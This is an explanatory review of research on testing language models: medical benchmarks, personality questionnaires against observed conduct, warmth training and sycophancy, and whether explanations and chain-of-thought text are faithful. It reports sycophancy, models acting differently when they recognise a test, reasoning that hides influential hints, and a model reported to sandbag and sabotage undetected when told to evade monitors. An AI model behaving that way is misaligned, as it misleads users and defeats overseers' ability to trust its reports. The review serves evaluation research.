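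In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o came close to human judgements on a simple theory-of-mind task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do were also often inconsistent with its inferences about what they were thinking.

### Irrelevant detail and missing information

Researchers can also keep the question and change the material around it. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that seven models extracted between 92.5% and 95.0% of the information in tidy clinical cases. The researchers then rewrote the cases to resemble what patients say, with irrelevant remarks, emotional language, contradictions and events out of order. On an index of performance under these conditions, the models' scores ranged from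 0.64 to 4.98.

The index combines how much information a model recovered with how little irrelevant material it included and how concise it was, so the nearly eightfold range doesn't mean that one model made eight times as many mistakes as another. A doctor would want to resolve a contradiction, so it isn't an irrelevant detail. The test does show that tidy cases can hide large differences between models.

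A more direct test is to remove information that a question requires, because a model that still answers correctly must be relying on something else. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft selected 175 questions from a medical benchmark, all of which clinicians judged impossible to answer without the accompanying image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7% without it, whereas guessing among five options would give 20%.

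The researchers traced this to the answer options. When they replaced all the wrong options with ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, so the original set of options must have contained a clue. GPT-5 may have seen the set in training, or the wrong options may have given the right one away. *From Small to Large* offers some support for the first explanation, since the strongest models in that study could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions from their options alone.

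Answering without the image isn't necessarily a fault, because the prompts told the models to reply only with an option, and a student in an exam would guess too. But part of GPT-5's score with the image may also come from such clues. If so, that score overstates how well the model reads medical images.

For 40 questions, the researchers also replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret, so the fall doesn't reliably measure how often GPT-5 ignored what the image showed.

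A related change is to offer only wrong options. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that accuracy dropped substantially when models had to recognise this and decline to choose.

### New questions and wrong reasons

A model can't have memorised the answers to questions that didn't exist when it was trained. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to generate small rule-based systems and puzzles about them. One example is a bot that lets a software change proceed only if the tests pass and a reviewer approves. A model first has to follow the system step by step, and then identify which inputs were necessary for a given result. If the tests pass but the reviewer hasn't approved, the bot puts the change on hold. Only the missing approval was necessary for that result, because the bot would have held the change whatever the tests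 showed.

DeepSeek-R1 followed the systems correctly in 96.0% of steps but identified the necessary inputs in only 32.1%. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 82.6% and 32.8%. In nearly all the errors, the models listed inputs that were present but not needed. An engineer who asks a model why a system failed could get a similar list, which mixes the cause with conditions that merely happened to be present.

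Finding necessary causes is harder because it requires working out what would have happened with other inputs, so a lower score was to be expected. After training on these puzzles, much smaller models closed a large part of the gap and sometimes matched the bigger ones.

Researchers can also leave a question unchanged and grade the reasons along with the answer. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) did this with a Spanish medical exam, asking models to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option. The small model Qwen3-8B rejected a wrong option for a false reason in 38% of its correct answers. Three larger models did so in 13% to 19% of theirs. The models were no less confident in these answers than in those with sound reasons, so a user could not detect the false reasons from the models' confidence.

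Asking for reasons also changed the answers. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy fell from 77% to 62% when it had to explain each option. So a hospital that tests a model on answers alone, then asks it for explanations in practice, would be using the model in a way the hospital hasn't tested.

### When the test is at fault

A failed test may reflect the marking more than the model's ability. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on Australian clinical policy and asks each question twice, once without the relevant policy clause and once with it. A model that fails only without the clause lacks the information, while one that fails both times seems unable to apply the clause. The first results included 168 of these apparent reasoning failures.

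Many of the reasoning failures were correct answers in the wrong format. The scoring program rejected "the entire limb" because its answer key had an underscore between the words, and it rejected "2-6" when a model used a longer dash. After the researchers gave the models a list of answers to choose from on nine of the questions, the number of reasoning failures fell from 168 to 77. The list may also have made those questions easier, so not all of the 91 failures that disappeared were necessarily marking errors.

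One failure remained after the correction. A clause allowed exceptions in "exceptional circumstances", but 13 of 28 models given the clause answered that no exception applied. In a later version of the results, 20.1% of all answers were wrong because the model lacked information, and only 2.4% were wrong because it reasoned badly. A clinic could prevent most of these errors by giving the model the policy, but it could not have learned this from the overall score.

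Some tests penalise the response a user would want. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of Japanese medical exams, removes the images from some questions. GPT-5 models occasionally replied that the figure was missing, and the benchmark scored this as wrong. GPT-4o got only 3.4% in Microsoft's test without images because it usually refused to answer, which is safer than a lucky guess but also counted as wrong.

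A model can also detect a problem without telling the user. *RPCBench* (2026) tested seven models on recommendation requests that rested on a faulty premise. In 27% of the cases where a model identified the fault in its written reasoning, it did not point it out in its final answer.

### How far the results apply to current models

Every model in the potemkin experiment dates from early 2025 or before, so its error rates can't be applied to the leading products of late 2026. Saxena and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 20 billion weights and leave open whether the largest models have the same gap. Such results are good evidence that a gap between explaining and applying can occur, but they reveal little about any product now on sale.

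More recent evidence comes from altered medical questions. In *From Small to Large* (November 2026), all twelve models scored lower without answer options. Fewer than 4% of the multiple-choice questions were missed by every model, and on most of those the models largely agreed on an answer that differs from the official key. The key may well be wrong in some of these cases. At this level, a slightly higher score on the standard exam is weak evidence that a model is better at medicine.

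Progress in theory of mind can be uneven. In a test in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models had to say where a character believed an object was. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made frequent errors. GPT-5 was nearly perfect and did not show the human tendency to let one's own knowledge influence the answer. But GPT-5 scored 40.0% when Gu, Tafjord and colleagues asked whether people like Mary had acted reasonably. A company that wants an AI product to assess complaints about its staff would need to test it on that kind of judgement, because a near-perfect score for recognising beliefs would not have revealed the problem.

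## Tests of a model's character

An assistant that can judge a complaint fairly may still side with the user. Tests of competence don't reveal this bias because it depends on the assistant's character, meaning how it consistently tends to behave.

Researchers who study trust between people distinguish ability, integrity and benevolence. Integrity means keeping to principles such as honesty even when doing so is against one's own interests, and benevolence means caring about the interests of the person who trusts. A customer may trust a financial adviser's knowledge of pensions and still doubt his reasons for recommending a particular fund. Participants in the Reddit-assistant experiment rated these qualities separately.

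A buyer can apply the distinction to an AI product without deciding whether a model can care about anyone. The product shows integrity if it gives a user a correct answer that she won't like, and benevolence if its advice serves her even when other advice would please her more or earn the seller more. Judging either requires seeing how the product behaves in such cases, but most users see only its manner and what it says about itself.

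A model's manner is weak evidence of its character because it is easy to change. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with eight sliders for qualities such as decency, vibrancy and subservience. The sliders only changed the instructions sent to GPT-4.1 with each message, yet participants found the chatbot more human-like and reported greater trust. Some of that trust may have come from being in control, which participants also valued.

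### Warmth and accuracy

Training a model to be friendlier can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

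The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 4.9 percentage points on trivia and 8.6 points on medicine. For some questions, the researchers also added a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling or a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London.

| Question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
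|---|---|
| Nothing added | 7.4 |
| User expresses admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from separate statistical analyses, one of which put the gap on unaltered questions at 6.8 points, so small differences between the rows mean little. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, more than the average for ordinary questions.

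Several checks suggest that warmth itself made the models less accurate. Training three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies left their accuracy about the same or improved it. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but allowing for length reduced the accuracy gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The cold and warm replies may still have differed in other ways that affected accuracy.

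The experiment compares each model with an earlier version of itself. It doesn't show that the friendlier of two commercial products is less accurate, since the products will differ in many other ways. Large developers may also use more elaborate training that avoids the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, but they leave open whether this would work.

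The most useful finding for a company that wants a friendlier assistant is that the change barely showed up in standard tests. The warm models did as well as the originals in school mathematics and refused harmful requests about as often, and only the smallest model scored lower on general knowledge. Instructing a model to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects, but it still lowered one model's accuracy by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. A company that changes its assistant's tone should therefore test it again with users who are upset or mistaken. Errors may also be harder to catch, since Yazan and colleagues found that people accept more of them from a warm chatbot.

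### The case for personality questionnaires

Researchers often try to measure a model's character with questionnaires designed for people. The model rates statements such as "I am the life of the party" on a scale from 1 to 5, and its ratings give a score for each of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

The best-known evidence in favour comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, who later extended their work to newer models. They gave 18 models two questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. To get a spread of scores, they made 1,250 versions of each test, using every combination of 50 short biographies for the model to adopt, five wordings of the instructions and five forms of the rating scale.

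Researchers checked whether a model's answers about the same trait agreed with each other (reliability) and whether its scores related to other measures as they should (validity). Models without post-training did badly. In the best models, GPT-4o and Google's Flan-PaLM 540B, scores on two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

The questionnaire scores also predicted the personality that models showed in social media posts. The researchers told four models to adopt personalities at nine levels of each trait, such as extremely low or extremely high neuroticism, and had them write posts. Separate software then rated the personality in the posts. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

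This shows that a model can play an anxious or a sociable person consistently in two kinds of text. It provides little evidence of how the model behaves without an assigned personality. The comparison with people also favors the models, because the instructions included extremes that are rare among people, which widens the spread of scores and makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

### Where questionnaire answers and conduct part

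*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers 12 post-trained models gave to questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and self-control with their later behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. One task tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. Each model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. Other tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, stereotyped word associations, and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy and stayed the same on review.

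Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The answers had some relation to behaviour, since chance alone would normally produce far fewer significant links, but human psychology was little help in predicting the direction of a link. In the largest Qwen model, however, 82% of its links ran in the human direction.

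Assigning a model a personality changed its questionnaire answers much more than its behavior. Models told to be agreeable gave far more agreeable answers, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. A company that writes "you are careful and self-controlled" into its system prompt might therefore get an assistant that describes itself that way but takes the same risks as before.

One reason for the mismatch is that questionnaire scores may not measure traits at all. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate a trait from the habit of choosing high or low numbers whatever the statement says. They write the answer of respondent i to statement j as

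xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the trait, bᵢ is the habit, which they call response bias, and εᵢⱼ is noise. For neuroticism, kⱼ is +1 for a statement such as "I worry about things" and −1 for its opposite, such as "I keep my cool". If F is the average answer to the first type of statement and R the average answer to the opposite type, then

θ = m + (F − R) / 2 and b = (F + R) / 2 − m

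Suppose a person answers 4 and 2 on a five-point scale, and a model answers 4 and 4 (the figures are invented):

| | F | R | Trait θ | Response bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Model | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A questionnaire with only statements about being worried would give both the person and the model a neuroticism score of 4. Their answers to the opposite statements show that the person is fairly anxious, while the model tends to agree with both kinds of statement.

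Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, but 9% to 16% of those between people. Five models gave the same number for every statement. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the others, but on average still more biased than people. These results are compatible with the high correlations that Serapio-García and colleagues found, because a model can follow an instruction to play an anxious person even if its usual answers don't show any particular level of anxiety.

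### Better questions help only partly

It would be fairer to ask models about the specific behaviour being tested, since broad traits predict specific acts poorly even in people. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up to *The Personality Illusion*. They replaced statements like "I see myself as someone who is cautious" with statements about the task itself, such as an intention to flip cards carefully in a card game. They tested 11 models, giving them the questions and the task either in the same conversation or in two separate ones.

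| Behaviour | Correlation of answers with conduct, same conversation | Correlation of answers with conduct, separate conversations | Correlation of conduct between the two set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

When the questions and the test were in the same conversation, models' answers to the specific questions predicted their behavior about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs, while their Big Five answers predicted almost nothing. For sycophancy, the specific answers stopped predicting behavior when the questions were in a separate conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questions themselves had influenced the models, which tend to adopt a policy when asked to evaluate it. A buyer who asks an assistant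 whether it will contradict her when she is wrong, and then tests this in the same chat, may see better behavior than her customers will.

On implicit bias, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them in both set-ups. Across all the tasks, only two of the 11 models still showed a clear positive link between answers and conduct in separate conversations.

Questions about human traits and tasks may still miss how models differ. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers were highly consistent. The models also produced 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them.

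The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. The estimate is rough because it covers only 25 models, but the results make a strong average relationship unlikely. People and AI judges agreed much better about the replies (0.51), so the models' conduct did differ in ways that could be detected.

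More capable models don't seem to describe their own behavior more accurately. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models from three leading laboratories had become better at predicting how AI assistants in general behave, but not at identifying which tendencies were their own. An assistant's claim to be honest may therefore be true of assistants in general but wrong about the one making it.

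### When a model recognises the test

Testing how a model behaves avoids relying on its description of itself, but the model may behave differently during a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Test questions often sound artificial, and training can teach a model to respond to that tone in a particular way. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes research in which several families of models gave more socially desirable answers to Big Five questionnaires once they could infer that someone was evaluating them. This goes further than the finding that models can pick out test transcripts when asked, because here the models' answers changed.

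Suppose a model gives false assurances in 5% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80% of the test conversations. The test will show a rate of

(1 − 0.80) × 5% = 1%

Adding more conversations of the same type will only make the tester more confident in the wrong figure. A good result could mean that the model behaves well or that it detected the test.

Developers usually publish safety results for a new model in a document called a system card. A reader can check whether the card gives the share of tests in which the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, and whether it behaved differently in those cases. One sign is a remark in the model's reasoning text about being tested, but its absence doesn't prove that the model didn't recognise the test. Testers can also run the same task with and without obvious clues that it is a test,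 or compare test results with the model's behaviour in real use.

### Testing conduct directly

*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) argues for measuring a model's dispositions by the choices it makes in many structured situations. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turning questionnaire statements into 2,262 requests for advice. Each request offered two courses of action, and ten people chose the one they preferred. The researchers then collected 20 answers to each request from each of 25 models.

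In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked her savings or work schedule. All ten people would have waited, but Grok 4 told her to book. All 25 models had rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness. Yet on dilemmas that divided people, most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. On dilemmas where people largely agreed, even some leading models chose the opposite action 15% to 20% of the time.

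Repeating a scenario shows how often a model makes the same choice, but not whether the choice depends on the wording, so testers also vary the framing. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, added sadness or a false belief to the same question. A company testing an assistant for staff complaints could submit each case twice, once as the employee would tell it and once as the manager would. If the assistant favours whoever is writing, its two verdicts will conflict even though the facts are the same.

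Single questions can also miss behaviour that appears only later in a conversation. Lu and colleagues, for example, observed drift away from the assistant character after emotional disclosures. A test for a companionship or counselling product therefore needs long conversations in which the user becomes distressed or keeps returning to the same demand.

Records of real use show situations that test designers did not anticipate and how often they occur. Ibrahim and colleagues note, for instance, that their tests may overstate the risk if real users rarely combine personal disclosures, emotions and factual questions. A deployer's records could show how often users of its product do so. Such records are less useful for finding rare failures before release, and someone still has to determine which recorded answers were wrong.

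Testers with thousands of conversations to grade often use another model as the judge. Contreras found that models' descriptions of how responsive and helpful they were had a correlation of 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A developer that checked self-descriptions only against AI judges could conclude that they were accurate when people would disagree. Having people grade a sample of the same conversations would reveal the disagreement.

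All of these methods need a standard to test against. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) favours checking whether an agent keeps to an explicit behavioural profile across varied situations, rather than scoring it on human personality traits. For example, a shop could specify that its assistant must never promise a delivery date it hasn't looked up. Testers can check that rule in every conversation more easily than a trait like "conscientious", which they could interpret in many different ways.

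### How stable trained dispositions are

A model can have a stable tendency even if it describes that tendency wrongly, so the failure of self-reports doesn't show that models have no character to measure. There is good evidence for such tendencies. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that a model chose the same action in more than 91% of its repeated answers, on average, even when people were evenly divided. The researchers repeated each question with identical wording, used single replies, and told the models to commit to one option. The result shows that the choices weren't random, but not that they would stay the same if the wording changed.

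The results of Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that some tendencies depend much less on context than others. A model's implicit bias was almost the same whether or not the questionnaire came first (a correlation of 0.98). The questionnaire strongly changed sycophancy (−0.02), but this result does not measure how much sycophancy varies between ordinary conversations. A deployer could reasonably expect a biased model to stay biased, but would need to test for sycophancy in the contexts its own users create.

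Training experiments offer more direct evidence, because researchers know which disposition they tried to create. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models learned to respond as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor who believed, for example, that they were incapable or worthless. The beliefs persisted in all 30 combinations of model and setting, including when the model received a standard assistant prompt. On other tasks, most models with the "incapable" belief said "I don't know" 7 to 16 percentage points more often, and the effects on behaviour reappeared in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model.

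*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar spread after training on choices alone. Models that learned to predict the choices of a depressed person began to write about fatigue and failure in unrelated contexts. In the Oxford experiments, training on a warmer style also affected answers about medicine and conspiracy theories.

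In these experiments, researchers deliberately trained a strong tendency into a model. The results show that such a tendency can persist and spread, but not that a commercial developer's attempt to train honesty has succeeded. Because tendencies can spread, a developer may also get one it never intended along with the one it wanted, which makes the results of training hard to predict.

How well one model's record predicts another's conduct depends on the behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* estimates how much of the measurable variation in each behaviour was specific to the individual model. The share was about 4% for which subjects models find difficult, but about 97% for how they act as agents in situations governed by a policy. A deployer can therefore learn something about a new model's weak subjects from other models, but has to test its conduct as an agent separately. The deployer also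 has to test a model again after further training. When the researchers trained a model on records of its own behaviour, the behaviour changed, which left the records partly out of date.

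## What a model's account of itself reveals

A model that describes its personality wrongly might still accurately describe how it reached a particular answer. Users can ask the model to explain its answer afterwards, read the reasoning text it wrote before answering, or ask how confident it is. Researchers call an account "faithful" if it matches the process that produced the answer, whether or not the reasoning was good or the answer correct.

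### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers. Single units in such a network tend to do many unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a "replacement model" that imitates the network with simpler units called features. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

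For 36 + 59, they found two paths running in parallel:

- **Rough size:** Features for "near 36" and "near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit:** A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, and the arithmetic is right. But when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before.

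Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations people have written, but has to develop its own way of doing them internally. Explaining and calculating are then separate skills, so the model can do a sum without being able to describe how it did it. The potemkin experiment found the reverse problem, in which models could define concepts they couldn't apply.

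A user who believed the false explanation might trust the model with much longer sums, because the school method works for numbers of any length. The two paths may not handle sums that long.

The model's account of itself could also hide how widely it uses its addition skill. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is stronger evidence than the tracing alone because they changed the original model rather than its imitation.

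### Whether an explanation helps predict the next answer

An explanation that gets the mechanism wrong may still help a user predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models. In one task, a model decided from a short description whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its decision. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about another patient who differed in one or two details. It made this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

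gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation, and A₁ is the accuracy with it. In a hypothetical case where an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%.

The explanations were informative, but they achieved only 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in prediction, over 7,000 pairs of cases in health, business and ethics. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

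In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the vehicle continue, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Someone who read only the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that sex mattered.

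All the questions had two possible answers, and language models made the predictions. People might learn more or less from the same explanations.

### Hints that the reasoning text leaves out

A model's chain of thought looks like better evidence of how it works than an explanation given afterwards, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it to reach that answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that, in a sample of papers, 38% of those on medical AI and 63% of those on autonomous systems presented chain of thought as a way to interpret the model.

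The usual test of this assumption is to plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it in its reasoning. Young (2026) describes how the test developed in *Lie to Me*. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put six types of hint into exam questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so readers could not treat detail as a sign of completeness.

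Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then with hints that all pointed to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option. One hint only moved the wrong option to first place, and it rarely worked. With the other five, models switched about a third of the time.

| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Share acknowledged in the reasoning |
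|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Hidden data label it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Size was a poor guide to which models would acknowledge hints.

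These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its figure in the 2025 experiment, and Young thinks more explicit hints, changes to the model and different grading criteria may all have contributed. Young mainly used another language model to grade whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which began with a keyword search, gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with 53.9% from the main grader, presumably because the reasoning can mention a professor without giving his opinion as the reason for the answer. Some switches may also have happened by chance.

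For ordinary use, the ranking of the hints matters more than the exact rates. Models were least likely to acknowledge an expert's opinion and an earlier answer, the two hints that resemble normal conversation. If a manager mentions that the company's lawyer thinks a clause applies, the model may give several paragraphs of reasoning to the same conclusion, with no sign that the lawyer's view influenced it.

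Final answers revealed even less. In a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one option, so there was little reason for a short reply to discuss anything else. Whatever the cause, a user who sees only the final answer misses most of these acknowledgements.

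Reasoning can also be unfaithful without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that argue for "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked whether Y is bigger than X. At least one of those arguments must be wrong, and something other than the stated reasons probably produced both answers.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said he had worked out the answer as 4. The model can't directly compute that cosine, so it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to match. On a problem it could solve, the square root of 0.64, it always ended with the correct answer. Anyone can suggest different answers and check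 whether the reasoning changes with them, without seeing inside the model.

### When a task needs the written steps

Some researchers think these experiments make reasoning text look less useful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an unmentioned hint may mean the account is incomplete rather than false, since any short text must omit most of a large parallel computation. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) accepts that readers can't take everything in the text at face value, but examines whether it contains enough information to monitor a model in practice. METR, an independent evaluator, compares the text to a scratchpad. Someone who can't do long division in her head has to write down the steps, so her notes show how she did it.

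If this is right, models should find it hard to use a hint silently when using it takes real work. Emmons and colleagues found this for Google's Gemini models, and Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the test on 11 models from six families. Some hints stated the wrong answer directly. Others required a calculation, such as numbering the alphabet from A = 0 and finding the letter for (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the hint points to C.

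When given a simple hint, models chose the wrong answer without mentioning the hint more often than they chose that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. When the hint required a calculation, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that followed the hint generally wrote out the calculation.

The result supports the scratchpad view, but the models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't decode them or were less inclined to use them. Dhoot acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

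Which tasks need written steps also depends on the model. Most of the models needed them to find the remainder when the product of two large numbers is divided by 4, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. This task is easier than it looks, because the remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number. Even when models could decode a hint without writing out the steps, they usually wrote them anyway. Dhoot warns that models could stop doing this if developers trained them against the monitors that read their reasoning.

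### Why newer models are harder to read

The scratchpad argument weakens as models do more without writing out their reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete far more tasks without any chain of thought than its predecessors could. Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

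OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model can control its reasoning text better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. These results come mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade, and in other tests it broke fewer safety rules than its predecessor. Still, OpenAI concludes that developers also need ways to audit models without relying on their reasoning text.

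Hint tests alone can't establish that reasoning text is faithful. Davies and Bearman describe three problems, each of which needs its own test:

| Problem | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it. | Plant a hint and see whether the text acknowledges it. |
| Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation. | Remove or alter steps and see whether performance changes as expected. |
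| The exact wording carries a hidden code. | Reword the text without changing its apparent meaning and see whether performance drops. |

OpenAI found no evidence of hidden codes in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, no leading developer reports results for a full set of these tests, and those that report some results use different methods.

### Stated confidence

A model can also state how likely its answer is to be correct. This number is part of its output, like the rest of the answer, and may differ from the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured.

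*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, compared stated confidence with accuracy for 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test but underconfident on easier science questions. Subtracting nine points from every stated figure would therefore correct the average but make the models even more underconfident on the easier questions.

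To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, the researchers asked models to predict a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached, and to estimate the chance that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual probability. The models gave an average chance of 34.2% that their predictions were within one year, but the actual chance was 9.6%.

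Models that reason before they answer did much better on this task. Across all four ranges, they stated an average chance of 53.5%, and the actual chance was 54.2%. The other models stated 66.5%, and the actual chance was 52.8%. The expected calibration error was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the others. But a life table is a well-known source of probabilities, so these results don't show that reasoning models would be as well calibrated about a contract or a diagnosis.

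Newer models can also be good at indicating which of their answers are likely to be right. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. These figures are rough because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight.

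Asking each question three more times and using the level of agreement as a measure of confidence was less informative, with an AUC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. All three extra answers repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Sonnet's.

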